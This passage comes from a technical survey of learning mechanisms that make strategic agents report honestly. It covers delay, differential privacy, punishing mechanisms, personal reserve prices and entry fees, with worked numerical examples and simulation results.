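In the simpler of their two mechanisms, Dai and colleagues use epochs of T^(1/3) rounds. They prove that in the near-truthful equilibrium described earlier, regret is on the order of T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and the planner never exceeds a budget. In this equilibrium, on the order of nT^(2/3) rounds may contain larger lies. The planner can run the mechanism without knowing γ.

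The planner does need a rough idea of γ to judge whether the guarantee is useful over her horizon. If T is a million, each epoch has only 100 rounds. With five agents and γ = 0.9, the calculation above leaves 175 rounds unprotected, so no round in the epoch is protected. Some rounds become protected when T is between seven and eight million, and half of each epoch is protected when T is about 80 million. The regret bound needs an even longer horizon to be useful. With five agents and five allowances of 0.25, its constant is at least 2,000, so for any T below eight billion the bound exceeds T, which is the most she could lose.

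The proof adds up the rounds in each epoch that could go wrong: the test rounds, about one per epoch, the final rounds in which agents may tell larger lies, and the rounds in which two agents' adjusted values are so close that a small lie changes the winner. To keep these near-ties rare, Dai and colleagues assume that the shadow cost of an agent's consumption has a bounded density at every shadow price. No distribution satisfies this at a shadow price of zero, because the cost is then always zero. But the proof needs only that near-ties are rare, and smoothly distributed values would also ensure that.

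Fixed shadow prices also slow learning. If consumption could follow any pattern, a planner who changed the shadow prices only L times could lose on the order of T/√L. She also loses in proportion to L through tests and lies. The total is smallest when L is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. Dai and colleagues call this the price of incentives.

### Predicting the next epoch

Here, however, values and electricity use are independent draws from fixed distributions, so consumption does not follow an arbitrary pattern. If past reports were nearly honest, the planner can use them to forecast consumption in the next epoch. For any candidate λ, she works out who would have won each earlier round at that price and averages the electricity those jobs would have used.

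She wants to use the forecast to choose λ, but the forecast depends on λ. So she looks for a fixed point, a shadow price she would still choose after seeing the forecast it produces. An exact fixed point may not exist, because a tiny change in λ can switch the winner of a past round and make the forecast jump. Dai and colleagues prove that an approximate one always exists and is good enough for their bound.

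A forecast reduces the planner's error about total consumption in an epoch of ℓ rounds from as much as ℓ to the order of √ℓ, most of which is random variation. She can therefore use about √T epochs of about √T rounds each and keep regret on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order even when all agents are honest. In this equilibrium, misreports larger than 1/√t in round t occur in at most on the order of n√T rounds.

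The longer epochs also deter misreports better. With a million rounds, an epoch now has about 1,000 rounds, and misreports larger than 0.001 can be profitable only in the last 240 or so. Epochs of 100 rounds gave no protection over the same million rounds.

For both mechanisms, the theorems establish only that a good equilibrium exists. Chassang and Kapon (2022), in *Prior-free dynamic allocation under limited liability*, point out that repeated auctions with payments often have worse equilibria too. Bidders who lose much of their surplus to payments could instead take turns winning at low prices, and go back to competing if anyone breaks the arrangement. The regret bounds also count only the value of the jobs. The planner keeps the payments, so agents may be worse off than under a less efficient rule that charges nothing.

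Both mechanisms extend to a planner with several identical units in each round. The planner must then charge the full VCG payments, because with a common price, an agent who wins several units could lower the price of every unit by underreporting her value for the last one. In a test, the planner still offers a single unit at a random price and compares that price with one of the agent's reported unit values, chosen at random.

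### Simulations with agents that learn to lie

Dai and colleagues tested the mechanisms on simulated agents that learn by trial and error. Five agents with γ = 0.9 played the same 1,000-round game 1,000 times. Each used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run payoff of every possible report given the agent's current value, the time elapsed and the shadow prices. The agents reported at random at first and experimented less with each repetition.

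In the basic setting, values are uniform on [0,1] and each job uses random amounts of five resources, each with an allowance of 0.25 a round. The other settings change one feature at a time. For comparison, the researchers ran two standard shadow-price rules that charge no payments and treat reports as honest. The table gives the better result of the two on each measure. Welfare is a percentage of the best total achievable in hindsight. The rank correlation between values and reports is 1 if higher values always go with higher reports, and 0 if there is no relation.

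| Setting | Welfare, no payments | Welfare, simpler mechanism | Welfare, predicted prices | Rank correlation, no payments | Rank correlation, simpler mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 67.8 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Agents available at random | 59.0 | 85.5 | 89.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Separate budgets for two sides | 82.0 | 89.3 | 85.6 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Valuable jobs use more | 53.0 | 81.3 | 85.0 | −0.09 | 0.69 |
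| Up to three units a round | 69.8 | 88.9 | not reported | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The gains over the standard rules are large, but those rules charge nothing, so agents have an incentive to exaggerate. The comparison therefore does not show how much epochs and tests improve on payments alone. Dai and colleagues examined this separately in the setting with two budgets, where only agent 1 draws on one of the budgets.

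Payments alone gave the highest welfare, 92.6 per cent. Adding epochs reduced it to 90.7, and then adding tests reduced it to 89.3. Reports became slightly more honest at each step, with the rank correlation rising from 0.304 to 0.320 and then 0.341. The share of rounds in which the slot went to the right agent, given the current shadow prices, rose from 45.9 per cent with payments alone to 53.5 per cent with all three parts, mostly because of the epochs.

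A planner who cared only about welfare over 1,000 rounds would have done best with payments alone. For a game this short, the theorem prescribes epochs of ten rounds, so one round in ten would be a test. The argument about delay would also protect none of the rounds, so the simulations show how the mechanism behaves where its guarantee does not apply. A correlation of 0.34 is far from honest reporting. But agents that learn by trial and error may miss manipulations that a bidder with its own analysts would find, so the simulations may understate the risk of relying on payments alone.

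Predicted shadow prices raised welfare in three of the four settings tested. In the setting with two budgets, a small change in a shadow price switched so many past winners from one side to the other that the search for a fixed point often failed. Each update took 31 to 173 milliseconds, compared with less than one for the simpler mechanism.

### Waiting before using a report

Reports early in an epoch take far longer than necessary to deter lying before they affect the next shadow price, while reports in the last rounds affect it almost immediately. A planner could ensure a delay of at least 200 rounds for every report used to calculate the next shadow price by leaving out the last 200 of every 1,000 rounds. Lies in those last 200 rounds could then affect later terms only through the budget they used up.

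*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) also relies on delay, in a problem with a single agent. Each round, the agent's type is drawn from a finite set and the agent reports a type. The designer then chooses an action at random, using the probabilities she announced for that report, and the agent takes an action that she cannot see. She observes the outcome and her own reward, but she does not know either side's reward function, the type distribution, the agent's discount factor or the number of rounds. The agent knows all of these and her algorithm.

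The delay makes the agent behave almost as if only the current round mattered, so the designer can treat each report as a sign of what the agent currently prefers. Adding a constant to a type's rewards, or scaling them up, does not change which report that type likes best, so the designer needs to learn only each type's relative preferences among her actions. She does this with a procedure like binary search, offering rules and seeing which types the agent reports. The number of rounds this takes grows only as a power of the logarithm of the precision she wants.

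When the principal chooses a rule, she is optimistic about her own reward and pessimistic about the agent's incentives, so she keeps a margin in case her estimates of the agent's preferences are slightly wrong. Wu and colleagues prove regret on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors.

With a margin, a delay can also work without random tests. Suppose every false report lowers the agent's payoff by at least 0.01 in the current round and raises it by at most 1 in each later round. If γ = 0.9 and the designer waits 66 rounds before using a report, the future gain is smaller than the loss and honesty is exactly optimal. With γ = 0.99, the designer has to wait 917 rounds. A fixed minimum loss is possible only with a finite list of types.

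Wu and colleagues' assumptions ensure that such margins exist. Every type must occur with positive probability, no two types may have the same relative preferences, and some truthful rule must stay truthful if its probabilities change slightly. Two types with the same relative preferences would always like the same reports best, so no rule could give both a strict reason to be honest.

### Balancing accounts with patient agents

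Delay works only if agents are impatient. Chassang and Kapon's method works better the more patient agents are, and it does not estimate the type distribution. They consider a public body that allocates land, water or loans to people who can pay only out of what they produce. VCG payments would give efficient allocations without knowledge of F, but a farmer whose harvest fails cannot make the payments. Values may follow any random process that past allocations do not affect, so past reports need not help predict later ones.

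The designer keeps a running account for each agent. It starts at zero, rises with the output that the others lose because the designer takes this agent's reports into account, and falls with the agent's payments. A positive balance is a debt. The designer also keeps an account of her own shortfall, the total output lost so far because she ignored somebody's report. In each round she either uses all the reports or ignores one agent's. The probability of ignoring agent i is

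i's debt / (the designer's shortfall + the sum of all agents' debts),

where negative balances count as zero. An agent in debt hands over her entire output for the round, and everybody else pays nothing.

If the shortfall is 30 and agent 1, the only one in debt, owes 10, the designer ignores her report with probability 10/40, or 25 per cent. If ignoring her proves wasteful and the shortfall grows to 90, the probability falls to 10 per cent. An agent loses influence when she owes a lot and her reports are of little use to the group, and regains it when her reports are valuable.

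Chassang and Kapon treat all these balances as regrets and control them with David Blackwell's 1956 method. They choose the probabilities and payments so that the changes in the positive balances, each weighted by the size of its balance, sum to at most zero. The sum of the squared positive balances then grows at most in proportion to T, so each balance grows at most in proportion to √T. Over a long horizon, every agent therefore pays almost exactly for the harm she causes.

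An agent's total payoff is then close to the group's total output minus what the others would have produced if the designer had ignored her. She cannot change what the others would have produced without her, so she wants total output to be high and reports honestly, as under the team payments described earlier. By the theorem, for any ε above zero, if the horizon is long enough, no agent can gain more than ε per round on average by lying while the others are honest.

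The horizon has to be very long for the limit on the gain per round to be small. With five agents and output of at most 1 each, adding up the terms in the proof gives a limit of about 34√T on the total gain. That is 0.34 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.034 a round over a million.

This is consistent with the lower bound for a patient buyer, which concerns revenue. The designer does not need to observe output. Chassang and Kapon prove the same result when agents report both their values and their output. An agent who claims her harvest failed pays less now, but her debt grows and she loses influence over later decisions.

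The basic version can fail after unusual histories. An agent who has built up a large credit has little reason to be honest, because she can harm the others for a long time before she owes anything. A designer who has excluded an agent for many rounds may want to erase the record, and agents who expect this will not fear exclusion. Chassang and Kapon therefore modify the accounts so that large credits do not build up, and measure the shortfall from whichever past round makes it largest, so that an agent who resumes making useful reports soon regains her influence. Honest reporting is then approximately optimal after every history, and the result extends to agents who discount the future if their discount factor is close enough to 1.

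## Limiting the influence of any one report and penalising lies

A designer who waits many times the agents' patience H before using reports must work with an out-of-date rule. She can instead use every report from the next round on, if no single report changes the odds of any later rule by much. A lie then gains the agent little in later rounds, so a small penalty is enough to outweigh that gain.

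### Differential privacy

The method comes from data protection. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy in 2006 for organisations that want to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. The organisation adds randomness, so that changing one person's answer barely changes the probability of any published result. Formally, a random rule q is η-differentially private if, for any two sets of reports x and x′ that differ in one report, and for any set A of results,

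Pr[q(x) is in A] ≤ e^η × Pr[q(x′) is in A].

For small η, the factor e^η is about 1 + η. With η = 0.01, one report can raise the probability of a result from 50 per cent to at most about 50.5 per cent.

Suppose the result is a rule that an agent will face, and her payoff under it lies between 0 and 1. Changing her report multiplies her expected payoff by at most e^η, so a lie can gain her at most e^η − 1, which is less than 2η when η is at most 1. This bound holds for every type and every set of rival reports, so the designer does not need to know F.

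McSherry and Kunal Talwar pointed this out in 2007 and gave a general way to build such rules, the exponential mechanism. The designer scores each option and picks it with probability proportional to an exponential of its score. Suppose a seller with unlimited copies charges 1,001 buyers the same price. Of these, 501 value a copy at 1 and the rest at 1/2, so a price of 1 earns 501 and a price of 1/2 earns 500.5. If she charged whichever price would earn more according to the reports, one buyer with value 1 could halve the price by reporting 1/2. If she instead picks each price with probability proportional to exp(0.02 × revenue), this lie raises the chance of the lower price only from 49.75 to 50.25 per cent. The liar's expected gain is then 0.0025 instead of 0.5.

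The seller loses little by randomising if there are many buyers. When 600 of 1,000 buyers have value 1, she picks the wrong price 12 per cent of the time, but when 6,000 of 10,000 do, she picks it about twice in a billion times. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) lists resilience to collusion as another benefit. Ten buyers who lie together can change the probability of each price by a factor of at most e^(10η).

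Sometimes the seller doesn't need to add randomness, because the best price against a large sample hardly depends on any one report. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* (Deng, Lavi and colleagues) measures how far this price falls when someone changes a few of the reports, and proves rates at which the effect shrinks as the sample grows. Such results need assumptions about the distribution. In the market with 1,001 buyers, for example, two distant prices bring in almost the same revenue, so one report can move the seller from one to the other.

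### Making honesty better than the alternatives

Under differential privacy, an agent does almost equally well whatever she reports. In the market where 600 of 1,000 buyers have value 1, each of these 600 gains about 0.001 by reporting 1/2 and risks nothing, since a price of 1 leaves her no surplus. If all 600 do this, the seller almost always charges 1/2, and revenue falls from 600 to 500.

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, raised this objection and found a remedy. In one of their examples, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each candidate attends whichever funded programme she prefers. Her payoff is 1 for her first choice, 2/3 for the second and 1/3 for the third. If the government funds the pair with the highest total payoff, a candidate can help her first choice by ranking her second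 choice last.

Most of the time, the government uses the exponential mechanism to pick the pair and lets candidates choose freely. With a small probability μ, it draws a pair at random and sends each candidate to the programme that she ranked higher. If a candidate swapped her second and third choices, a third of these random draws send her to the one she likes less, which lowers her utility by 1/3. Any other false ranking also reverses at least one pair.

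This second rule is a punishing mechanism, which the literature also calls a commitment mechanism. It is designed only to penalise lies, without regard to the government's objective. Its penalty gap β is the smallest expected loss from any lie, which is 1/9 here. Honest reporting is optimal if μβ is at least 2η, the most a lie can gain under the first rule. To meet this condition when η = 0.001, the government has to use the punishing mechanism at least 1.8 per cent of the time.

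Nissim and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall in average payoff is on the order of √(ln n / n) for n candidates. For 10,000 candidates their bound is 0.49, which is uninformative because even the worst pair has a shortfall of at most 1/3. For a million candidates the bound is 0.06.

### A lottery in every round

Huh and Kandasamy extend this construction to T rounds. The designer has a list of N candidate mechanisms, each truthful in a single round. At the start of each round, she scores every candidate by the total it would have achieved in all earlier rounds, based on the reports. She then draws one with probability proportional to exp(κ × score). This is the Hedge algorithm, a standard online learning method, with learning rate κ.

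The punishing mechanism then applies with probability μ, and otherwise the candidate from this draw applies. The agents see this lottery before they report.

Hedge is the exponential mechanism, applied afresh in every round. If the designer's objective lies between −1 and 1 in each round, changing a report moves a candidate's score by at most 2, which makes each draw 4κ-differentially private. Huh and Kandasamy prove that truthful reporting is Nash incentive compatible over the whole horizon if the draws are η-differentially private, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and

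μβ ≥ 4ηH.

The left side is the smallest average loss from a lie in the current round, and the right side is the most the lie can gain afterwards, 4η per round over H effective rounds. For Hedge, the condition becomes μβ ≥ 16κH.

### Removing the last lie first

The proof supposes that all agents except one are truthful. The others' reports then don't depend on what she does, so her expected payoff depends only on her own sequence of reports. On average, no plan that reacts to what she sees does better than the best fixed sequence.

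Suppose an agent replaces the last lie in a fixed sequence of reports with the truth. In that round, she gains at least μβ on average, because the punishing mechanism lowers a liar's payoff by at least β and lying never raises her payoff under the other candidates. She is truthful in every later round either way, so the correction changes only the probabilities of the candidate mechanisms in those rounds. Differential privacy limits her loss from this change to 4η per round, and the later rounds together are worth at most H times the current one. Under the condition above, the correction therefore cannot reduce her total payoff.

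The new sequence has one fewer lie, and the same argument applies to the lie that is now last. After finitely many steps, no lies remain and her payoff has not fallen at any step.

Each comparison in the proof changes only one report, so it is enough for each round's draw to be private on its own. The proof never directly compares full honesty with a plan of 100 lies, which could change the odds of later rules by a factor of e^(100η). The usual definition of privacy for sequences of decisions requires the whole sequence of T draws to be private, which takes much more noise. Unmodified Hedge satisfies the weaker, per-round requirement.

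The argument also works whatever the agent reported before the lie she corrects, so honesty remains optimal for someone who has already lied, as long as the others are truthful from then on.

### How often the punishing mechanism has to run

Huh and Kandasamy set κ = 1/√(HT) and μ = 16κH/β. The regret is then at most

4κT + (ln N)/κ + 2μT.

The first two terms are the usual regret from learning with Hedge, and the third is the regret from the punishing rounds. For a fixed list of candidates and a fixed β, regret is on the order of √(HT). This bound does not apply to the fully patient buyer used to prove the T/4 lower bound.

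With H = 10 and β = 0.1, the punishing mechanism runs in about 51 per cent of rounds when T is one million, and in 5 per cent when T is 100 million. Below 256,000 rounds, the formula for μ gives more than 100 per cent, so the designer would have to run the punishing mechanism in every round and would learn nothing useful.

A slower learning rate gives a lower regret bound here, because almost all of the regret comes from the punishing rounds. With 100 candidates and a million rounds, the settings above give a bound of about 1.03 million, out of a possible 2 million. If the designer lowers κ from 0.0003 to about 0.00004, she needs the punishing mechanism in only 6 per cent of rounds, and the bound falls to about 243,000. Honest reporting is still optimal, since μ and κ fall together. In general, the best learning rate gives regret on the order of √(HT ln N / β).

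The designer has to choose these numbers in advance, so she needs an upper limit on H. If she prepares for H = 10 and meets an agent with H = 100, the condition fails and the theorem no longer guarantees honesty.

### Punishing without money

Neither part of the lottery requires payments. In another of Huh and Kandasamy's examples, a town decides every day where along a street to put its mobile clinics. Residents live at the points 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, and a resident's payoff is 1 minus her distance from the clinic she uses. Each candidate mechanism is a fixed placement of the clinics, and residents go to the nearest one whatever they reported. Lying does not lower a resident's payoff that day, but it can bring the clinics closer to her on later days.

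The punishing mechanism picks two neighbouring points at random, puts one clinic on the left point and all the others on the right, and admits each resident only to the clinic nearest her reported location. Suppose m = 4 and a resident who lives at 1/2 reports 3/4. If the mechanism draws the points 1/2 and 3/4, she has to travel 1/4 although there is a clinic where she lives. This happens one time in four, so lying adds 1/16 to the distance she travels on average. In general, β is at least 1/m².

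With m = 3, β is 1/9. If H = 10, under the general settings the town must run the punishing mechanism every day if the horizon is shorter than about 207,000 days, or 570 years. But these settings allow for the possibility that one report moves the day's score across its whole range. If the town scores placements by the average payoff of its n residents, one report moves a score by at most 1/n, and the condition relaxes to μβ ≥ 8κH/n. With 1,000 residents, a horizon of 1,000 days and κ = 0.01, the town need only run the punishing mechanism on about 0.7 per cent of days, or one day in 140.

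### Finding a punishing mechanism

A clinic placement affects all residents at once, so the penalty gap does not depend on how many there are. Scarce goods are harder to handle. Huh and Kandasamy also consider a computing cluster in which each user needs a certain number of processors and gets no benefit from fewer. Their punishing mechanism picks one user at random and draws a number between 1 and twice the size of the cluster. She gets the processors she asked for if this number is above her reported demand, and none otherwise. Exaggerating lowers her chance of getting any processors, and asking for too few leaves her job unfinished.

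Each user faces this test only once in n rounds on average, so the penalty gap shrinks as the number of users grows. With 100 users and 100 processors, the gap is 1/20,000. Nissim and colleagues make the same point about letting a randomly chosen agent dictate the outcome. That also makes agents honest, but the penalty for lying is inversely proportional to the number of agents.

The penalty gap also depends on how finely types vary. A seller with unlimited copies can punish by offering everyone the same random price, which works like the test prices in Dai and colleagues' mechanism but tests every buyer at once. The penalty gap of this punishing mechanism is 1/420 if values come in steps of 0.1 and 1/40,200 if they come in steps of 0.01. With H = 10 and 101 candidate prices, Huh and Kandasamy's settings would then require punishment in each of about the first four trillion rounds. With the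 best learning rate, the number of rounds falls to about 15 million.

Huh and Kandasamy use a discrete list of types because β is zero if values can be any number. They note that an approximate punishing mechanism would give approximate honesty for continuous types.

### Continuous values and reports that are almost honest

Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, allow any value between 0 and 1 and require only that bidders' reports be close to their true values. One bidder arrives each day and may return later with a different value. The seller posts a price from a grid with steps of size α. With probability α, she picks one at random. Otherwise she adds noise to each price's total revenue against past reports and picks the price with the highest noisy total.

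The seller stores partial totals of the reports and adds noise to each one. After day 14, for example, she adds up the noisy totals for days 1 to 8, 9 to 12 and 13 to 14. Each report enters only about log T partial totals, so she needs much less noise than if she added fresh noise to each day's running total. That method would need noise on the order of √T to hide one report, because the report counts towards the total on every later day.

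A bidder whose report differs from her value by more than 2α loses at least α³/2 on average, because the random price may fall between the two. Misreporting can raise her later payoff by at most 2ηH. If the seller sets η = α³/(4H), this gain cannot exceed the loss, so every equilibrium report lies within 2α of the true value. Unlike Dai and colleagues' guarantees, this result holds for all equilibria in which bidders respond optimally after every history.

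The resulting regret is on the order of H^(1/4) T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, even if the seller sees only whether the bidder buys. With H = 10 and a million rounds, this is about 56,000, compared with 3,200 for √(HT). According to Huh and Kandasamy, the same analysis gives √(HT) if values are discrete, so most of the difference comes from allowing continuous values.

The omitted constants are large. For α = 0.1 and H = 10, η is 0.000025. Over a million rounds, the formula in the proof gives noise of more than 50 million on each partial count of reports, although no count can exceed one million. The guarantee becomes informative only over far longer horizons.

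### What bidders may see

Huang and colleagues assume that each bidder sees only her own reports and outcomes. They need this assumption because their bidders are not exactly truthful, and a bidder may use past prices to decide how much to shade her reports. One lie can then change later prices, which change later reports. The histories with and without the lie therefore differ in many reports, so a differential privacy guarantee that covers a change in only one report is not enough.

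They treat everything after the lie as a calculation that starts from the noisy totals. The other bidders follow strategies that are fixed functions of what they see, and they do not see the lie, so it can affect them only through those totals. If the seller published all bids, rivals could respond to the lie directly and the argument would fail. Huh and Kandasamy allow agents to see everything, because in their equilibrium the rivals are truthful whatever they see.

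When several bidders compete on the same day, one bidder's report can affect whether another wins. The seller must therefore also randomise the allocation so that changing one report barely affects everybody else's outcomes, a requirement called joint differential privacy. Meeting it takes a large market. If half the bidders can win, α is 0.1 and H is 10, the theorem requires about 20 million copies a day, ignoring constants and logarithms.

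### Learning Myerson's auction

The methods above compete with the best single price or the best mechanism on a list. In *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues (2019) aim for the revenue of Myerson's optimal auction. In each round, one bidder from each of n populations, each with its own type distribution, competes for a supply of identical items. No bidder takes part in more than H rounds, and each sees only her own outcomes. The seller keeps a noisy histogram of each population's reports and runs Myerson's auction as if the histograms were the true distributions.

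Every such auction is exactly truthful in a single round, so a bidder can gain only by influencing the histograms. If values are at most 1 and the others are truthful, her total gain from lying is at most Hη(2 + 1/T). With H = 10 and η = 0.001, this bound is about 0.02, however long the horizon. Average revenue approaches the optimum as T grows if the seller also records values on an increasingly fine grid.

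Abernethy and colleagues also give a second version in which reports close to the true values form an exact equilibrium. Rivals may react to what they see in this version, so the seller also randomises the winners and payments, and sometimes runs an auction that punishes lies. The theorem assumes that the distribution of equilibrium reports changes little from one round to the next. They argue that reports could otherwise be too erratic to learn from, but a designer cannot check this assumption before running the mechanism.

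The second version also loses more revenue. For a single item and values up to 1, the bound on the loss per round includes a term of (12Hη)^(1/3), which is 0.49 for the same H and η. Making η a thousand times smaller reduces this term to 0.05, but the seller then has to add more noise elsewhere. The loss per round does not shrink to zero as T grows, so total regret is proportional to T. For a fixed η, the term grows without limit as H increases, so if H grows with T, however slowly, the regret bound eventually exceeds T, while √(HT) stays below T as long as H is below T.

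## Using the other agents' reports to set terms and to catch lies

Delay postpones the effect of an agent's report on her own future terms, and differential privacy shrinks it, but neither removes it. If several agents draw their types from the same F, the designer can remove the effect by setting each agent's terms from the others' reports alone. The designer can also compare each agent's reports with the others' to catch lies when she cannot charge payments.

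### Leaving out a buyer's own bid

Segal (2003), in *Optimal Pricing Mechanisms with Unknown Demand*, applied this idea in a single round. In the simplest case, the seller has enough units for every buyer. For each buyer, the seller estimates demand from the other buyers' bids and charges the price that would maximize profit if that estimate were correct. The buyer's own bid determines only whether the buyer gets a unit at that price, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy whatever the type distribution F is. Segal proved that as the number of buyers grows, the seller's profit converges to that of a monopolist who knows demand.

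In theory, a seller could earn more with the side bets described earlier, which take the buyers' whole surplus. According to *Optimal Monopoly Mechanisms with Demand Uncertainty*, Segal excluded them by requiring that no buyer ever pay more than her value, since in many markets a buyer can refuse to pay more than that.

Leaving out a buyer's own bid when setting her price can lose a lot of revenue if two prices are almost equally good. Suppose that 501 buyers value a copy at 1 and another 501 value it at 1/2. Charging everybody either 1 or 1/2 would earn 501. A buyer with value 1 faces 500 rivals who share her value and 501 who don't, so the best price against them is 1/2, which she pays. A buyer with value 1/2 faces 501 rivals with value 1, so the best price against them is 1, which she refuses. The seller earns only 250.5.

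She can avoid this by splitting the buyers at random into two halves and charging each half the price that would earn the most from the other half's bids. A buyer's bid still has no effect on her own price. If one half has 255 buyers with value 1 and the other has 246, the seller earns 496.5.

### Reserve prices for patient bidders

*Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2021) applies the idea to bidders who return. Two or more bidders compete in a second-price auction every round, each with a new value drawn from F. They care about their average payoff over an infinite horizon, so they are as patient as possible. Delaying the use of reports does not deter such bidders from lying, and a seller with only one of them cannot keep regret low.

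Suppose first that the seller uses all past bids to compute one reserve price for all bidders. With two honest bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the reserve is 1/2 and each bidder expects 0.083 per round. Now let one of them report 0.378 whenever her value is between 0.378 and 2/3, and the truth otherwise. The reserve falls to 0.378, her payoff rises to 0.109, and the seller's revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.383. With no reserve the seller would earn 0.333, so one bidder's misreports remove about 40 per cent of the revenue gained from the reserve.

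Some sellers have tried simpler remedies. When Ostrovsky and Schwarz set reserve prices from past bids in a large experiment at Yahoo!, they left out the highest bid in each auction. But a bidder's losing bids still affect the reserve prices, and she can lower those bids without giving up anything in that auction.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh instead give each bidder a personal reserve, the price r that maximises r times the share of the *other* bidders' past bids that are at least r. The highest bidder wins the item if her bid meets her own reserve, and she pays the larger of that reserve and the second-highest bid. Otherwise, the seller keeps the item.

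A bidder still influences her rivals' reserves, but these do not affect her payoff. If a rival with a higher bid misses his reserve, she doesn't get the item. If she wins, she pays at least the highest rival bid, whether or not that rival met his reserve. She therefore faces a second-price auction in every round, with a reserve that she cannot change. As long as the others are truthful from then on, truthful reporting is best for her after every history and for every F, so she doesn't need to know F.

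The rule that the seller sometimes keeps the item is needed to deter lies. Suppose the seller instead removed every bidder who missed their own reserve and sold to the highest of the rest. With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], bidder 2 could report 1 whenever her value is at least 1/2. The best price against her reports is then 1, so the seller never sells to bidder 1, and bidder 2 gets the item at 1/2 whenever she wants it. Her payoff rises from 1/12 to 1/8 per round. Under the original rule, this lie would often make her beat a bidder with a higher value and pay more than the item is worth to her.

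A bidder whose value is below her reserve can report any other number below it without losing anything. Such lies do not lower her own price, but they distort the data that the seller uses for other bidders. To give her a strict incentive to be honest, the seller can set all reserves to zero in a small random share of rounds, without announcing which. If the share is 1 per cent, the seller loses at most 1 per cent of the revenue that a seller who knew F would earn.

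Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that, for distributions like the uniform, exponential and normal, the seller loses at most on the order of √(T log T) in total revenue over T rounds. She can set the reserves from a moving window of recent bids. To get within a fraction ε of the best revenue, she needs a window on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² rounds, or about 46,000 rounds for 1 per cent if the constant is 1.

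The method also works for items that differ in ways everybody can see, such as the page where an advertisement will appear, if these features change all bidders' values equally. The seller estimates their effect from the other bidders' past bids and adjusts those bids to the current item. She then sets the reserve slightly below the price that would earn the most against the adjusted bids, so that a small estimation error does not price the bidder out.

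Competition can protect even a common reserve from manipulation if bidders' values never change. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, study a seller who knows that F is one of two distributions, a high one or a low one. The reserve rises permanently once anybody bids above a threshold. A bidder with a high value can hide it by bidding below the threshold, but this helps her only if every rival also bids below it. With ten rivals who each have a 30 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, the reserve would stay low only 3 per cent of the time. Truthful reporting is then approximately optimal, and in their numerical examples revenue is up to 23 per cent higher than with the best fixed reserve.

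### Charging for entry

A seller who can charge bidders before they learn their values can earn more than she could with any reserve price. With two uniform bidders and no reserve, each bidder expects a payoff of 1/6 from the auction. If the seller knew F, she could charge each bidder 1/6 to enter and earn an average of 2/3 a round from the fees and the auction together, which is the winner's entire expected value.

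Kanoria and Nazerzadeh estimate the fee from the other bidders' reports. The seller runs N auctions without fees, computes what a typical bidder gained in them, and subtracts a safety margin of √(2 ln N / N). With N = 10,000, the margin is 0.043, so the fee is about 0.124 and revenue is about 0.58 a round.

A bidder might overbid during the first N rounds to raise her rivals' fees and drive them away. To discourage this, the seller simulates the bids of anyone who refuses to pay the fee, using their bids from a random early round. If a simulated bid is the highest, nobody gets the item. A small incentive to lie remains, because a bidder whose rival bid low early on would rather face the simulation than the rival. The mechanism is only approximately BIC, since a bidder could gain on the order of √(log N / N) per round by lying.

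Deng, Guan and colleagues (2025) use the same device in *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms*, where each buyer reports a whole distribution and commits to bidding in line with it. The seller sets each buyer's entry fee from the distributions that the others report, and she still simulates excluded buyers. If all buyers share one distribution, she gets the entire surplus.

If the distributions differ, the guarantee is far weaker. With two buyers, one version guarantees at least the smaller of 1/48 of the total welfare and twice the revenue of a second-price auction. Deng, Guan and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism of this kind can improve on their general guarantee by more than a constant factor.

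### Where others' bids mislead the seller

Bidders still have reason to bid truthfully under Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's reserves when their distributions differ, but the reserves are then wrong. If bidder 1's values are uniform on [0, 1] and bidder 2's on [0.2, 1.2], bidder 1 faces a reserve of 0.6 and bidder 2 a reserve of 0.5, when the best reserves are the other way round. The seller loses 1.9 per cent of the best possible revenue. The loss grows with the square of the difference, so it is small when the distributions are close, but it can reach most of the revenue when they are far apart. If bidder 2's values are uniform on [9, 10], she wins every time and pays 0.625 on average, although a seller who knew the distributions could charge her 9.

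The argument for honesty also assumes that the other agents report truthfully. Suppose that two uniform bidders agree to report 0.3 whenever their values lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Prices of 0.3 and 0.7 earn the same against these reports, and a seller who picks the lower one sets both reserves at 0.3. Each bidder then expects 0.16 a round instead of the 0.083 expected under truthful reporting. The seller earns 0.318, less than she would with no reserve.

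Either bidder could do even better, earning 0.176, by bidding honestly while the other kept to the agreement. But the other's reserve would then climb back to 1/2, so he would notice and could stop shading too. The agreement therefore depends on the bidders' patience, which is harmless when a bidder acts alone because reserves are personal. Collusion is harder with more bidders, since each reserve then depends on many people's reports. Deng, Lavi and colleagues bound how far a learned price can fall when a given number of reports change, and the same bound applies when a group changes its reports together.

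### Fixed shares when F is known

Without payments, an agent loses nothing by claiming the highest possible value, unless claiming it today means she receives fewer items later. Designers who know the type distribution F have three main ways to create this tradeoff.

The first is a quota. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) traces much of the later work to Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, who required each agent to make each report as often as F predicts. If values are equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each agent may use each report 100 times over 1,000 rounds.

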